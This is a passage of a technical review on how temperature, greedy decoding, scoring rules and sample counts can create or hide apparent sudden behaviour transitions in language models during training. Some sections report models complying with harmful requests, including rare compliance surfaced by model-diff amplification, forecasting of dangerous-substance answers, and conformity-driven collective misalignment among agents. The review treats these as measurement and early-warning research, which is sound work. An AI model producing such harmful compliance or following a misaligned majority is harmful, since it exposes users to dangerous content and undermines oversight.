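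Greedy decoding has no variance within a prompt, apart from rounding effects, so repeating a greedy run adds no information. But this doesn't make the greedy rate more precise. In the same example, each prompt's greedy score is 0 or 1, which triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points for greedy decoding and 2 points for unlimited sampling at T = 1. Greedy decoding would need 600 prompts to bring its error down to 2 points. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, except when studying the model at the new temperature. A sweep is such a study, and its greedy curve needs the most prompts.

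Related prompts also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on two tests with groups of related questions. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and 3 times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage. A ninth as many independent questions would also be expected to triple the standard error. Ten rewordings of one harmful request are a group of this kind.

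Using the same prompts at every temperature makes comparisons between temperatures more precise. If prompts' scores at two temperatures have a correlation of 0.5, taking the difference prompt by prompt halves the variance of the average difference compared with using separate sets of prompts. Miller's example compares two models, but the same formula applies to two temperatures.

### Cheaper ways to get the same curves

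Teacher forcing should come first, because a single pass covers every temperature. Scoring one 400-token text, prompt included, for each of 475 prompts at 20 checkpoints takes 3.8 million input tokens. At Astra's input price, that would cost $38, a twentieth of the cost of sampling. The results also show where the log-odds rise quickly, which helps the team decide where to sample.

Next, the team can sample coarsely over the whole run, then densely around the rise. With 100 outputs per checkpoint at each of T = 0 and T = 1, the coarse pass takes 4,000 outputs. The dense pass covers six checkpoints at all five temperatures, with 475 outputs for each combination, and takes another 14,250. The total is 38% of the full design. The coarse pass should include T = 1, because greedy decoding alone could miss the start of the rise. The dense pass should use fresh outputs, because if the team picks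 checkpoints for their high rates and then counts the same outputs again, part of the apparent rise will be due to chance.

#### Reweighting samples from T = 1

One can also sample only at T = 1 and calculate the rates at lower temperatures from those samples. Each output is weighted by its probability at the lower temperature (computed from the stored logits) divided by its probability at T = 1. A similar method estimates an early checkpoint's rate from a later checkpoint's outputs.

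The method is correct on average, but its variance grows quickly with length. Suppose every position has a 90% token and a 10% rival. At T = 0.5 their probabilities are 98.8% and 1.2%, so the weight is multiplied by 1.10 each time the output contains the favourite and by 0.12 each time it contains the rival. The average squared weight is 1.086 for one token and 1.086^L for L tokens, and dividing the number of outputs by it shows roughly how many direct samples they are worth:

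| Length in tokens | Worth of 475 outputs at T = 0.9 | Worth of 475 outputs at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 473 | 438 |
| 10 | 455 | 209 |
| 50 | 381 | 8 |
| 300 | 127 | practically nothing |

Reweighting can therefore fill in nearby temperatures with little compute, but it can't replace sampling at T = 0.5 for outputs of ordinary length. Only the text up to the point where the outcome is settled counts toward that length. If the first word decides whether a reply is a refusal, the team can weight that word alone, and the first row of the table applies.

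Reweighting from a lower temperature to a higher one works worse than the reverse. Going from samples at T = 0.5 to T = 1, the average squared weight is 1.64 per token, so 475 outputs of 10 tokens give about as much information as 3 outputs sampled directly at T = 1. The team should sample at the higher temperature and leave truncation off, because reweighting cannot restore outputs that truncation removed.

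### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. They first find each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an output for that prompt shows the behaviour. Most of the danger lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

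For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability Q above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Between these two points, −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity, it reaches 3.07 at the next step, so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed 4.6%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms, and extend it.

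They tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for an onset point, and results from only ten prompts depend heavily on which prompts the team drew.

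These forecasts extrapolate across prompts at a single checkpoint, not across training steps, so they could show that a checkpoint already has a behaviour that ordinary sampling misses, but not when that behaviour will become common. They take little compute only where teacher forcing works. To measure whether freely generated answers contained useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to draw at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. They suggest abandoning unpromising prompts early and weighting samples towards harmful outputs, but leave both ideas to later work.

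### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a quicker way to find rare behaviours. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, samples each token from exaggerated logits:

amplified logits = later logits + α × (later logits − earlier logits)

The earlier and later logits come from two versions of a model given the same text, and α sets the strength of the exaggeration. In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When the model was asked an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without exaggeration, compared with about 1 in 30 at α = 0.3.

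A second test used intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning. The model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, both before this training and after 5% of the run. It complied in about 1 attempt in 300 after 30% of the run and 1 in 100 at the end. With α = 20, Goodfire got compliance in 1 attempt in 25 at the 5% checkpoint. This is useful early warning, though it comes from a single prompt. The zero compliance rates are also weaker evidence than 50,000 attempts suggest, because Goodfire sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.95, which can reduce the measured rate of a rare behaviour to exactly zero.

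Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. An onset curve made from amplified samples would be misleading, because amplification can itself create a cliff. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −6 and rise by 0.01 per step, and every checkpoint is compared with the starting model at α = 20. The amplified log-odds rise 21 times as fast. At T = 1, the midpoint comes at step 29 instead of step 600, and the width is 21 steps instead of 439. A team can use amplification to find which behaviours deserve a sweep, and should then measure them with the ordinary logits.

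### Access to closed models in late 2026

Everything so far assumes control over decoding and access to the logits. Customers of the leading closed models have little of either:

| Model | Temperature | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not adjustable | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable with reasoning off | Available with reasoning off |
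| Claude Opus 5 | Default only | Ignored in the OpenAI-compatible interface |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 only | Ignored in the OpenAI-compatible interface |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they can't be swept. The three models that do offer it can be swept only without reasoning, and the result may not carry over to the same models when they reason first. The log-probabilities cover only text the model has just written, so a customer can read the probability of an answer's first word but can't supply a long answer and have it scored.

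On Claude Opus 5, as on Opus 4.7, Anthropic rejects any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the permitted values for that model on Amazon's cloud service as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99. If that top-p works in the usual way, a behaviour whose token has a probability just below 1% can still have a measured rate of exactly zero. Customers can't get around this by writing the start of the answer themselves, since that isn't allowed either, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

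Some interfaces ignore a setting without returning an error. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface for calling Claude through OpenAI's software does this with requests for log-probabilities. The same page gives a temperature range of 0 to 1 with no exception for newer models, but the Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. Before paying for thousands of outputs, a team should send a few requests at different temperatures and check that the setting has an effect.

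Evidence on Google's Gemini models is more limited. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked why a request for log-probabilities had failed. A reply confirmed that Gemini didn't yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This doesn't show what Google's own interface allows.

These restrictions can create a jump in a comparison between model releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted a temperature setting, according to Anthropic, so an evaluator could test it at or near greedy decoding but would have to test Opus 5 at the default. If both models had log-odds of −0.2 for some behaviour, the measured rate would rise from 0% under greedy decoding to 45% at the default, even though the models did not differ. Evaluators who track a behaviour across releases can avoid this by measuring the older models again at T = 1 while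 they are still available.

The OpenAI and Anthropic guides list finished releases and no checkpoints from within a training run. Even with full control of temperature, a customer would get only one point on an onset curve per release, and successive releases may differ in size and training data as well as in the amount of training.

An outsider can still run the complete test on an open model by fine-tuning it and saving the checkpoints, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with DeepSeek-V3.1. This can show how a behaviour emerges during fine-tuning, but not how the original developer's training produced it. Only the developer of a closed model can find out whether decoding created a published cliff. An outsider who doubts the cliff can ask the developer for the rates at T = 1 and the log-odds for each prompt at each checkpoint. The developer could share these without releasing any weights, and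 they would settle most cases.

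## Which apparent transitions disappeared when decoding or measurement changed?

Several well-known jumps became gradual when researchers scored the same outputs differently or drew many more of them. None of these studies ran a full temperature sweep, and most plotted their curves against model size instead of training steps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, changed the scoring method. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the scoring method and drew up to 100,000 samples per question. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, varied the temperature, but on finished models. They argue for the reverse effect, in which an ability shows up under sampling but not under greedy decoding.

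| Study | What changed | Control variable | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | The score | Model size | Used for one model family |
| Hu and colleagues | The number of samples | Model size | Used to help predict hard questions |
| Joshi and colleagues | Temperature, number of samples and voting | None | Not used in the comparison |
| Prakash and Dontabhaktuni | Logit gap in place of probability | Training steps | Used throughout |

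*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closest to a temperature sweep across checkpoints, combining temperatures of 0, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7 with different stages of training. It tests whether a sudden shift in a model's written reasoning goes with a correct answer. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, tested on maths problems up to training step 450, such shifts went with lower accuracy at every temperature. This result relates two features of an output, so it is not an onset curve. The same outputs could presumably show how accuracy rose with training at each temperature, although the highest temperature is below T = 1.

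### Changing the score

Schaeffer and colleagues started with two arithmetic tasks on which GPT-3 had seemed to improve suddenly with size: multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers. They had access to four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with size. The models improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer.

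The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the model's size N. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, exact match succeeds with a probability of about p^L, while the expected edit distance is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

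| Probability of each token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

This is the same product of token probabilities that delayed the 20-token behaviour discussed earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

Small test sets add false zeros. At the exact-match rate of 0.03% in the table's top row, a model would almost always score zero on a test with 100 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. The larger test removed the false zeros, but p^L still rises steeply on an ordinary plot.

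The legend of the paper's arithmetic plots lists temperatures of 0 and 1, so the paper seems to include a small sweep over model size at each temperature. The text doesn't compare the two temperatures, and four model sizes are too few to locate a midpoint precisely.

#### A multiple-choice score that works like greedy decoding

Their most relevant result for temperature sweeps concerns multiple-choice questions. In a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, which is greedy decoding restricted to the listed options.

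Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA, a family of Google models, with the Brier score instead of the multiple choice grade, and its jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option. When that probability rises from 49% to 51%, the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24, but the multiple choice grade goes from 0 to 1. The comparison amounts to the teacher-forced half of a temperature sweep, with model size in place of training steps. The all-or-nothing grade produced a cliff even though the underlying probabilities rose smoothly.

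The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two scores, most claimed abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many combinations of task, score and model family, a few will show a jump by chance. They estimate about a million combinations, and although their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, the warning holds at either number.

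"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that a score can create a jump by itself, by producing such jumps deliberately. Small image-compression networks reproduced pictures with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the score counted only the pictures with an error below a cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Hu and colleagues object that a smoother score doesn't explain why exact match rises so suddenly, and exact match is often what people care about. The same applies to behaviour rates, because people can still receive suddenly more harmful answers when the log-odds rise smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that real jumps are impossible. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and their view is supported by some cases where continuous scores jump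 too.

#### The same change of scale during fine-tuning

Of these cases, only Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's word-choice experiment follows a model through training. In one small model, the sentence about "relief" switched to the right word only at step 49 of 50, while the sentence about "shock" already had the right word before training began. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni say the shape of each curve depends on where the logit gap starts and how fast it moves. A sharp curve for one sentence and a gentle one for another are therefore not evidence of two kinds of learning.

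### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu and colleagues addressed the false zeros without changing the score. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question from a model and checks each one until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and allowed at most 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems.

One experiment used seven sizes of model, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, each trained once on code alone and once on a mix of code and text. Small models that score zero on ordinary tests passed at rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. One of the tasks, naming films from strings of emoji, was a standard example of an emergent ability.

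The steady rise follows from the algebra above. If every token's loss falls at the same speed, the pass rate is

rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

with c and α now both positive. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, so ln(−ln(rate)) falls linearly with ln N. Hu and colleagues fitted this law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, question by question, and used it to predict the pass rates of the 2.4-billion model:

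| Task | Training data | Predicted | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 programming problems) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Films from emoji | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract gives only the smallest of the four errors, 0.05%. Sampling noise alone is probably several times larger, so a match that close is partly luck. The prediction also extends only 1.6 times beyond the largest model in the fit. Still, an error of 19% is small for an ability that an ordinary test would miss in the smaller models, and none of the four pass rates jumped away from the trend.

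Hu and colleagues removed the apparent jump just by measuring low rates more finely. They don't state the sampling temperature or repeat the measurements at another one, so their study provides little evidence about decoding.

#### Why they sampled instead of computing

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for not computing pass rates from token probabilities. A problem can have many correct solutions, and even a single solution can be split into tokens in several ways. In GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, the string "123" can be one, two or three tokens. Teacher-forced scoring normally uses only the standard split, so it gives a lower bound on the string's probability. The gap is probably small for most text, since models learn from text split in the standard way, but it could matter for numbers and unusual strings.

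They also found that chance matches can outnumber real successes when the success rate is very low. They removed nine of 50 film questions because the titles were common words such as "it", which even a weak model will sometimes write by accident. Large and small models passed those questions about equally often. A behaviour study has the same problem if its grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, a measured rate of 0.1% may consist entirely of grader errors, however many outputs the team draws.

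#### The estimate is too high for rare behaviours

The r/K estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, as Hu and colleagues prove, but its average is not the true rate. The error is large when r = 1. Suppose the true rate is 1%. There is then a 1% chance that the first attempt passes, which gives an estimate of 100%. This one outcome adds a full percentage point to the average estimate, and every other outcome adds more. Without a cap on attempts, the average for r = 1 is

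p × ln(1 / p) / (1 − p)

which is about 4.7% for a true rate of 1%. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the average estimate is about 11.5 times too high. With r = 2, it is about twice the true rate in both cases.

When r is 2 or more, the corrected formula is (r − 1) / (K − 1), which is right on average. If the second pass comes on attempt 201, it gives 1/200, or 0.5%, instead of 2/201, or about 1%. With r = 1 it always gives zero, so a team that uses it has to wait for at least two passes.

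The uncorrected estimate inflates low rates more than high ones, so the rise in an onset curve looks earlier and gentler. In the two-token example, the true rate at T = 1 reaches 5% at step 306, but the average r = 1 estimate reaches 5% near step 150, when the true rate is only 1.1%. A team using this estimator to reveal gradual change could therefore soften or even remove a real cliff.

It isn't clear how much this bias affects the published results. Hu and colleagues report pass rates for two programming problems, all multiples of 1/1,600. Some, such as 0.350625, can't equal 1 or 2 divided by a whole number of attempts. The rates therefore seem to be calculated from a fixed 1,600 samples, which avoids the bias.

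#### Tasks that still accelerated

More samples didn't make every task follow the law. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model must pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the line that should have been straight bent upward, because the pass rate increasingly outpaced the law as the models got larger. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. The five curves were gradual, but extrapolating the law from the small models would have predicted too low a pass rate for the large ones.

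The r = 1 bias can't explain this. When a pass rate follows the law exactly, the bias bends the line only slightly, and in the opposite direction over most of the range.

The need to reason in several steps, a common explanation for emergent abilities, does not explain growth faster than the law either. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the law but the steps improve at different speeds, the slowest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, which then grows more slowly than the law predicts. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms that can solve the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the five tasks better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. Each task also had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues describe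 their test of this idea as superficial.

### Can greedy decoding hide an ability?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues claim that some abilities show clear transitions across model sizes under sampling but nearly disappear under greedy decoding. This can happen in principle. In the earlier example of a behaviour with 20 possible openings, the behaviour was already common in samples while greedy decoding still produced none of it. But the paper's evidence for its claim is much less convincing.

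Joshi and colleagues mainly tested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Open models labelled reviews and Reddit comments for sentiment or sarcasm after seeing four or eight examples. For ten of the models, the researchers mapped results over a grid of temperatures from 0.05 to 1 and sample counts k from 1 to 64. At each point, they subtracted the accuracy of one greedy output from the accuracy of the majority label among k samples. With 16 samples, most models did 8 to 22 percentage points better than under greedy decoding. The gains on the grid peaked at temperatures near 0.7, usually with 8 to 32 samples.

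This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of outputs behind each answer. A majority vote is also a poor substitute for a behaviour rate, because it brings back a threshold and can therefore create a cliff. If a model shows a behaviour in 40% of single samples, a majority vote over 15 samples shows it 21% of the time, and a rate of 60% becomes 79%. In the two-token example, voting over 15 samples at T = 1 shrinks the width of the rise from 439 steps to about 131, roughly what single samples would give at T = 0.3.

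The grid's one-sample row is the fair comparison with greedy decoding. For Mistral-7B, the gain on sentiment falls towards zero below four samples, which suggests that most of the gain came from the vote. The colour scale also starts at zero, so the maps can't show where sampling made a model worse.

Some of the reported numbers conflict. The graph of accuracy against sample count has the word "Placeholder" in its caption, yet the text describes its curves in detail. In that description, LLaMA-3 8B rises from about 55% to 75% on sentiment, a gain of 20 points, but the grid for the same model and task shows a gain of only about 6. The text also says that larger Gemma-2 models gain less from sampling on sentiment, but in the grids the peak gain rises from 14 points for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17 for the 27-billion one.

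None of the in-context learning plots has model size on an axis, so they can't show a transition appearing or disappearing. Comparing models within a family doesn't solve this, because the grids cover at most two sizes per family. Until a corrected version resolves the conflicts, the gaps of 8 to 22 points are best read as a claim about the effect of voting on fully trained models.

#### One greedy output against one sample

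A cleaner example comes from *Scrouting* (2026), which trained an agent to find the files in a code repository that a task concerns and hand them to a coding agent. The comparison on 450 tasks uses a single output in each case:

| | Greedy | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handed over a result | 21.3% | 71.8% |
| Share of the right files found, when it did | 51.7% | 42.6% |
| Overall score | 11.0% | 30.6% |

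The third row is the product of the first two. Sampling made each result slightly worse, but the agent gave a result more than three times as often. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the agent again gave results three times as often, and their quality hardly changed.

Handing over a result counts as a behaviour here, and in *Scrouting* its rate differed by 50 percentage points between two decoding settings with the same weights. This may be because the agent can stop and answer at many points in a search. If it had ten chances and a 12% probability of answering at each, greedy decoding would never produce an answer, while sampling at T = 1 would produce one 72% of the time. *Scrouting* compares the settings for one trained agent, so it has no onset curve.

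In other studies, the choice of decoding made little difference. *EVALOOOP* (2025) counts how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can sustain. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds under greedy decoding and 6.37 under sampling, though the average could hide gains for some models and losses for others. *3DCodeBench* (2026) asked three Gemini 3 models to write code for 3D objects at temperatures from 0 to 2. For the two stronger models, results at 0, 0.7 and 1 were too close to tell apart. The smallest model, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7, and all three did worst at 2.

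Sampling can also lower a success rate, as it did in the arithmetic sweep by Suau and colleagues, where one unlucky draw could make an answer wrong. The search agent, by contrast, needed only one draw in favour of answering to give an answer.

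## Which transitions stayed when temperature or metric changed?

Other steep rises kept their shape when researchers changed the temperature or the score. Only one of these studies measured a whole curve at several temperatures, and it varied the size of a majority instead of the amount of training. The rest mostly replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, often on small models or model types already old by 2026.

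### Conformity at three temperatures

The closest case to a temperature sweep is a study of peer pressure among AI agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed a language model a list of other agents, usually 49, with the opinion each one supported. They then asked the model to choose between two opposing opinions. If N_a of N agents hold the first opinion and N_b hold the second, the first opinion's lead is m = (N_a − N_b) / N, which runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one kind of curve:

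P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

P(m) is the probability of choosing the first opinion, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own bias. The right-hand side equals σ(2β(m + h)), which is the same logistic curve that turns log-odds into a behaviour rate.

The main experiments used a temperature of 0.2. As a check, the researchers measured the curve again at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, using three pairs of opinions about gender, energy and climate change. The curves overlapped closely, and β and h varied by less than the uncertainty of the fit.

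The softmax formula predicts something quite different if one token decides the answer and its log-odds depend only on m. The rate would then be σ(z(m) / T), so β would be proportional to 1/T and h would stay the same. Between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5, β should fall fivefold. If β were 3 at T = 0.2, an invented figure, the prediction would be:

| Temperature | β | Width of the rise in m (10% to 90%) | Largest bias at which a group can get stuck |
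|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.83 | 0.05 |

The three curves are clearly different. The last column concerns the study's main claim, that a group of agents can settle on an opinion its members would not choose when starting from an even split. Each agent's answer goes into the list that the next agent sees, so a large enough majority can sustain itself. De Marzo and colleagues derive that this requires β > 1 and |h| < √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β. In the invented example, β would be 0.6 at T = 1, so no group could get stuck on such an opinion.

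#### Why the curves might overlap

Earlier tokens, such as a chain of reasoning, are an unlikely explanation. The prompt asked only for the opinion in square brackets, and the researchers had turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. In the gender and energy pairs, the two options differ from the first word. Both climate options begin with "climate change" and first differ at the third word, so the words before that are the same for either choice.

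Truncation doesn't explain the overlap either. The open models ran with top-p at 0.95, and with two candidate tokens, that setting doesn't change the width from 10% to 90%.

Variation between prompts is a more promising explanation. Every query gave the agents new random names and listed them in a new random order, so two prompts with the same m were different texts and could have different log-odds. If the log-odds had a spread of 2 logits across prompts, the curve at T = 0.5 would be only 8% wider than the curve at T = 0.1. With a spread of 0.5 logits, it would be 87% wider. The good fit of the tanh curve doesn't show whether prompts varied in this way, because prompt spread would produce a curve of nearly the same shape.

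De Marzo and colleagues found that β stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 agents to 500, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If each name on the list had a small independent effect, these effects would average out as the list grew, and the spread would shrink. With an initial spread of 2 logits, β should then rise about fourfold at T = 0.2. The spread would not shrink in this way if a few positions mattered most, such as the last names on the list, so prompt variation remains possible but unproven.

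The overlap shows that β hardly depends on temperature between 0.1 and 0.5, at least for these models and opinions. But when a model is strongly biased on a pair, the rate may be close to 100% over much of the range, and such curves would look alike at any temperature. The study also does not settle whether the choice switches abruptly on each prompt. If it does, β partly measures how much the order and names matter, not only how strongly the model conforms.

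The paper reports no token probabilities, but the code is public and both models are open, so someone could measure the log-odds for a few hundred shuffled lists at each m and compare their spread with the width of the curve. A curve at T = 1 would also help, since it would be 31% wider than the curve at T = 0.1 if the prompt spread were 2 logits.

#### A jump that comes from feedback

The groups themselves did change abruptly. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. With Gemma 3 27B and the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the other opinion, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. With an energy pair, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. When the researchers raised or lowered the number of stubborn agents step by step, the gender group flipped suddenly, at a different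 number on the way up than on the way down.

A group's opinion can therefore jump even when each agent responds gradually to the majority. Feedback between agents causes the jump, which requires neither a decoding threshold nor a change in the weights. Studies of agent groups should also measure a single agent's response, because a temperature sweep of the group alone could show a jump at every temperature even if the model's log-odds change gradually.

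### Tipping points under continuous scores

Several studies tested whether a transition remains under a continuous score, either in response to the "mirage" argument or in anticipation of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. It plotted their scores on 12 tests against pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, all three models performed no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose.

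Two of those four were multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. When the researchers scored these by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score instead of accuracy, the tipping point stayed in the same place.

The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only to the level of guessing. With four options, the score adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that switches from the second habit to the first therefore halves its error without learning anything about the questions.

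This result rules out the all-or-nothing score as the cause on the two exams. It also makes softmax a less likely cause than it would be for a rare behaviour, because at 25% the softmax curve has three quarters of its maximum steepness. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 would take a probability from 25% to 26.9%. A flat line at 25% therefore suggests that the log-odds of the correct option were not rising, as long as the model spread its probability across the options. If it instead put nearly all its probability on one option for most questions, and was wrong on three quarters of them, small shifts in log-odds could have gone unseen.

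The other two tests were English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The researchers scored both only by whether the generated answer matched exactly, so decoding or the length of the solution could still explain the tipping points on these tests.

The "tipping point" here is also milder than a cliff. Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to 2.2 and then rose gradually, so the curve bends at that point. The researchers suggest that the four tests are harder than the others. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so it is less likely that the delay arose merely because the models had to learn to answer by letter. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training data and tokeniser, because both affect the loss.

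#### A grammar transition in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two abrupt changes in BERT, a type of model from 2018 that fills in masked words instead of writing text. In each of three training runs with different random seeds, some attention heads began within a short window to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones in BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of sentence pairs. The loss fell steeply over the same 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

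Both original scores had a threshold. The attention score counted how often a head's largest attention weight was on the right word, and BLiMP counted how often the acceptable sentence had the higher score. Chen and colleagues replaced the first with the attention weight on the right word and the second with p / (p + q), where p and q are probabilities computed for the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, respectively. Both transitions remained clear with the new scores.

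They also checked whether the optimiser had taken larger steps at that time, which would squeeze a gradual change into fewer training steps. They plotted the scores against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled, and the transitions remained.

Decoding can't have caused these transitions, because BERT scored sentences the researchers supplied. The continuous BLiMP score is less conclusive about softmax's role. If the natural logarithms of p and q differ by 5, the score is 99.3%, so for pairs with large gaps it behaves almost like right-or-wrong scoring. The logarithm of p/q would have been a stricter test.

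Chen and colleagues also intervened in training by adding a penalty for attention between grammatically connected words. This gives stronger evidence of cause than any temperature sweep can. When the penalty applied throughout training, neither transition clearly appeared, and the model did not learn the harder grammatical abilities. A comparison of 25 finished BERT models showed no relationship between the attention pattern and BLiMP scores, so it would not have revealed this effect.

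The researchers concede that such sudden breakthroughs might disappear with a different architecture or optimiser settings. Their results support a real change within these runs but don't show that every model must learn grammar suddenly.

#### A transition that decoding could still explain

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also uses several continuous measures, but computes them from generated text. The model had 3.6 million parameters and was trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Between about epochs 230 and 250, statistics on how regularly correct words appeared in its output changed sharply, while the loss stayed smooth. Over the same period, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

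All the text came from a single decoding setting, which the paper describes both as a temperature of 1 and as greedy, although these are different procedures. If the researchers decoded greedily, a small shift in log-odds could have changed the most probable letter at many positions and produced much of the transition. Even with sampling, a word counts as correct only if the whole string appears in the training text, so longer words would appear late, as would any behaviour that needs several correct tokens.

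If decoding imposes a threshold before the statistics are computed, averaging many continuous statistics does not remove it. Five seeds showed the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely cause, but that does not test whether decoding produced the pattern. Because the model is small, repeating the measurements at several temperatures and adding teacher-forced probabilities would take little computing time.

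### Training runs that fall into two groups

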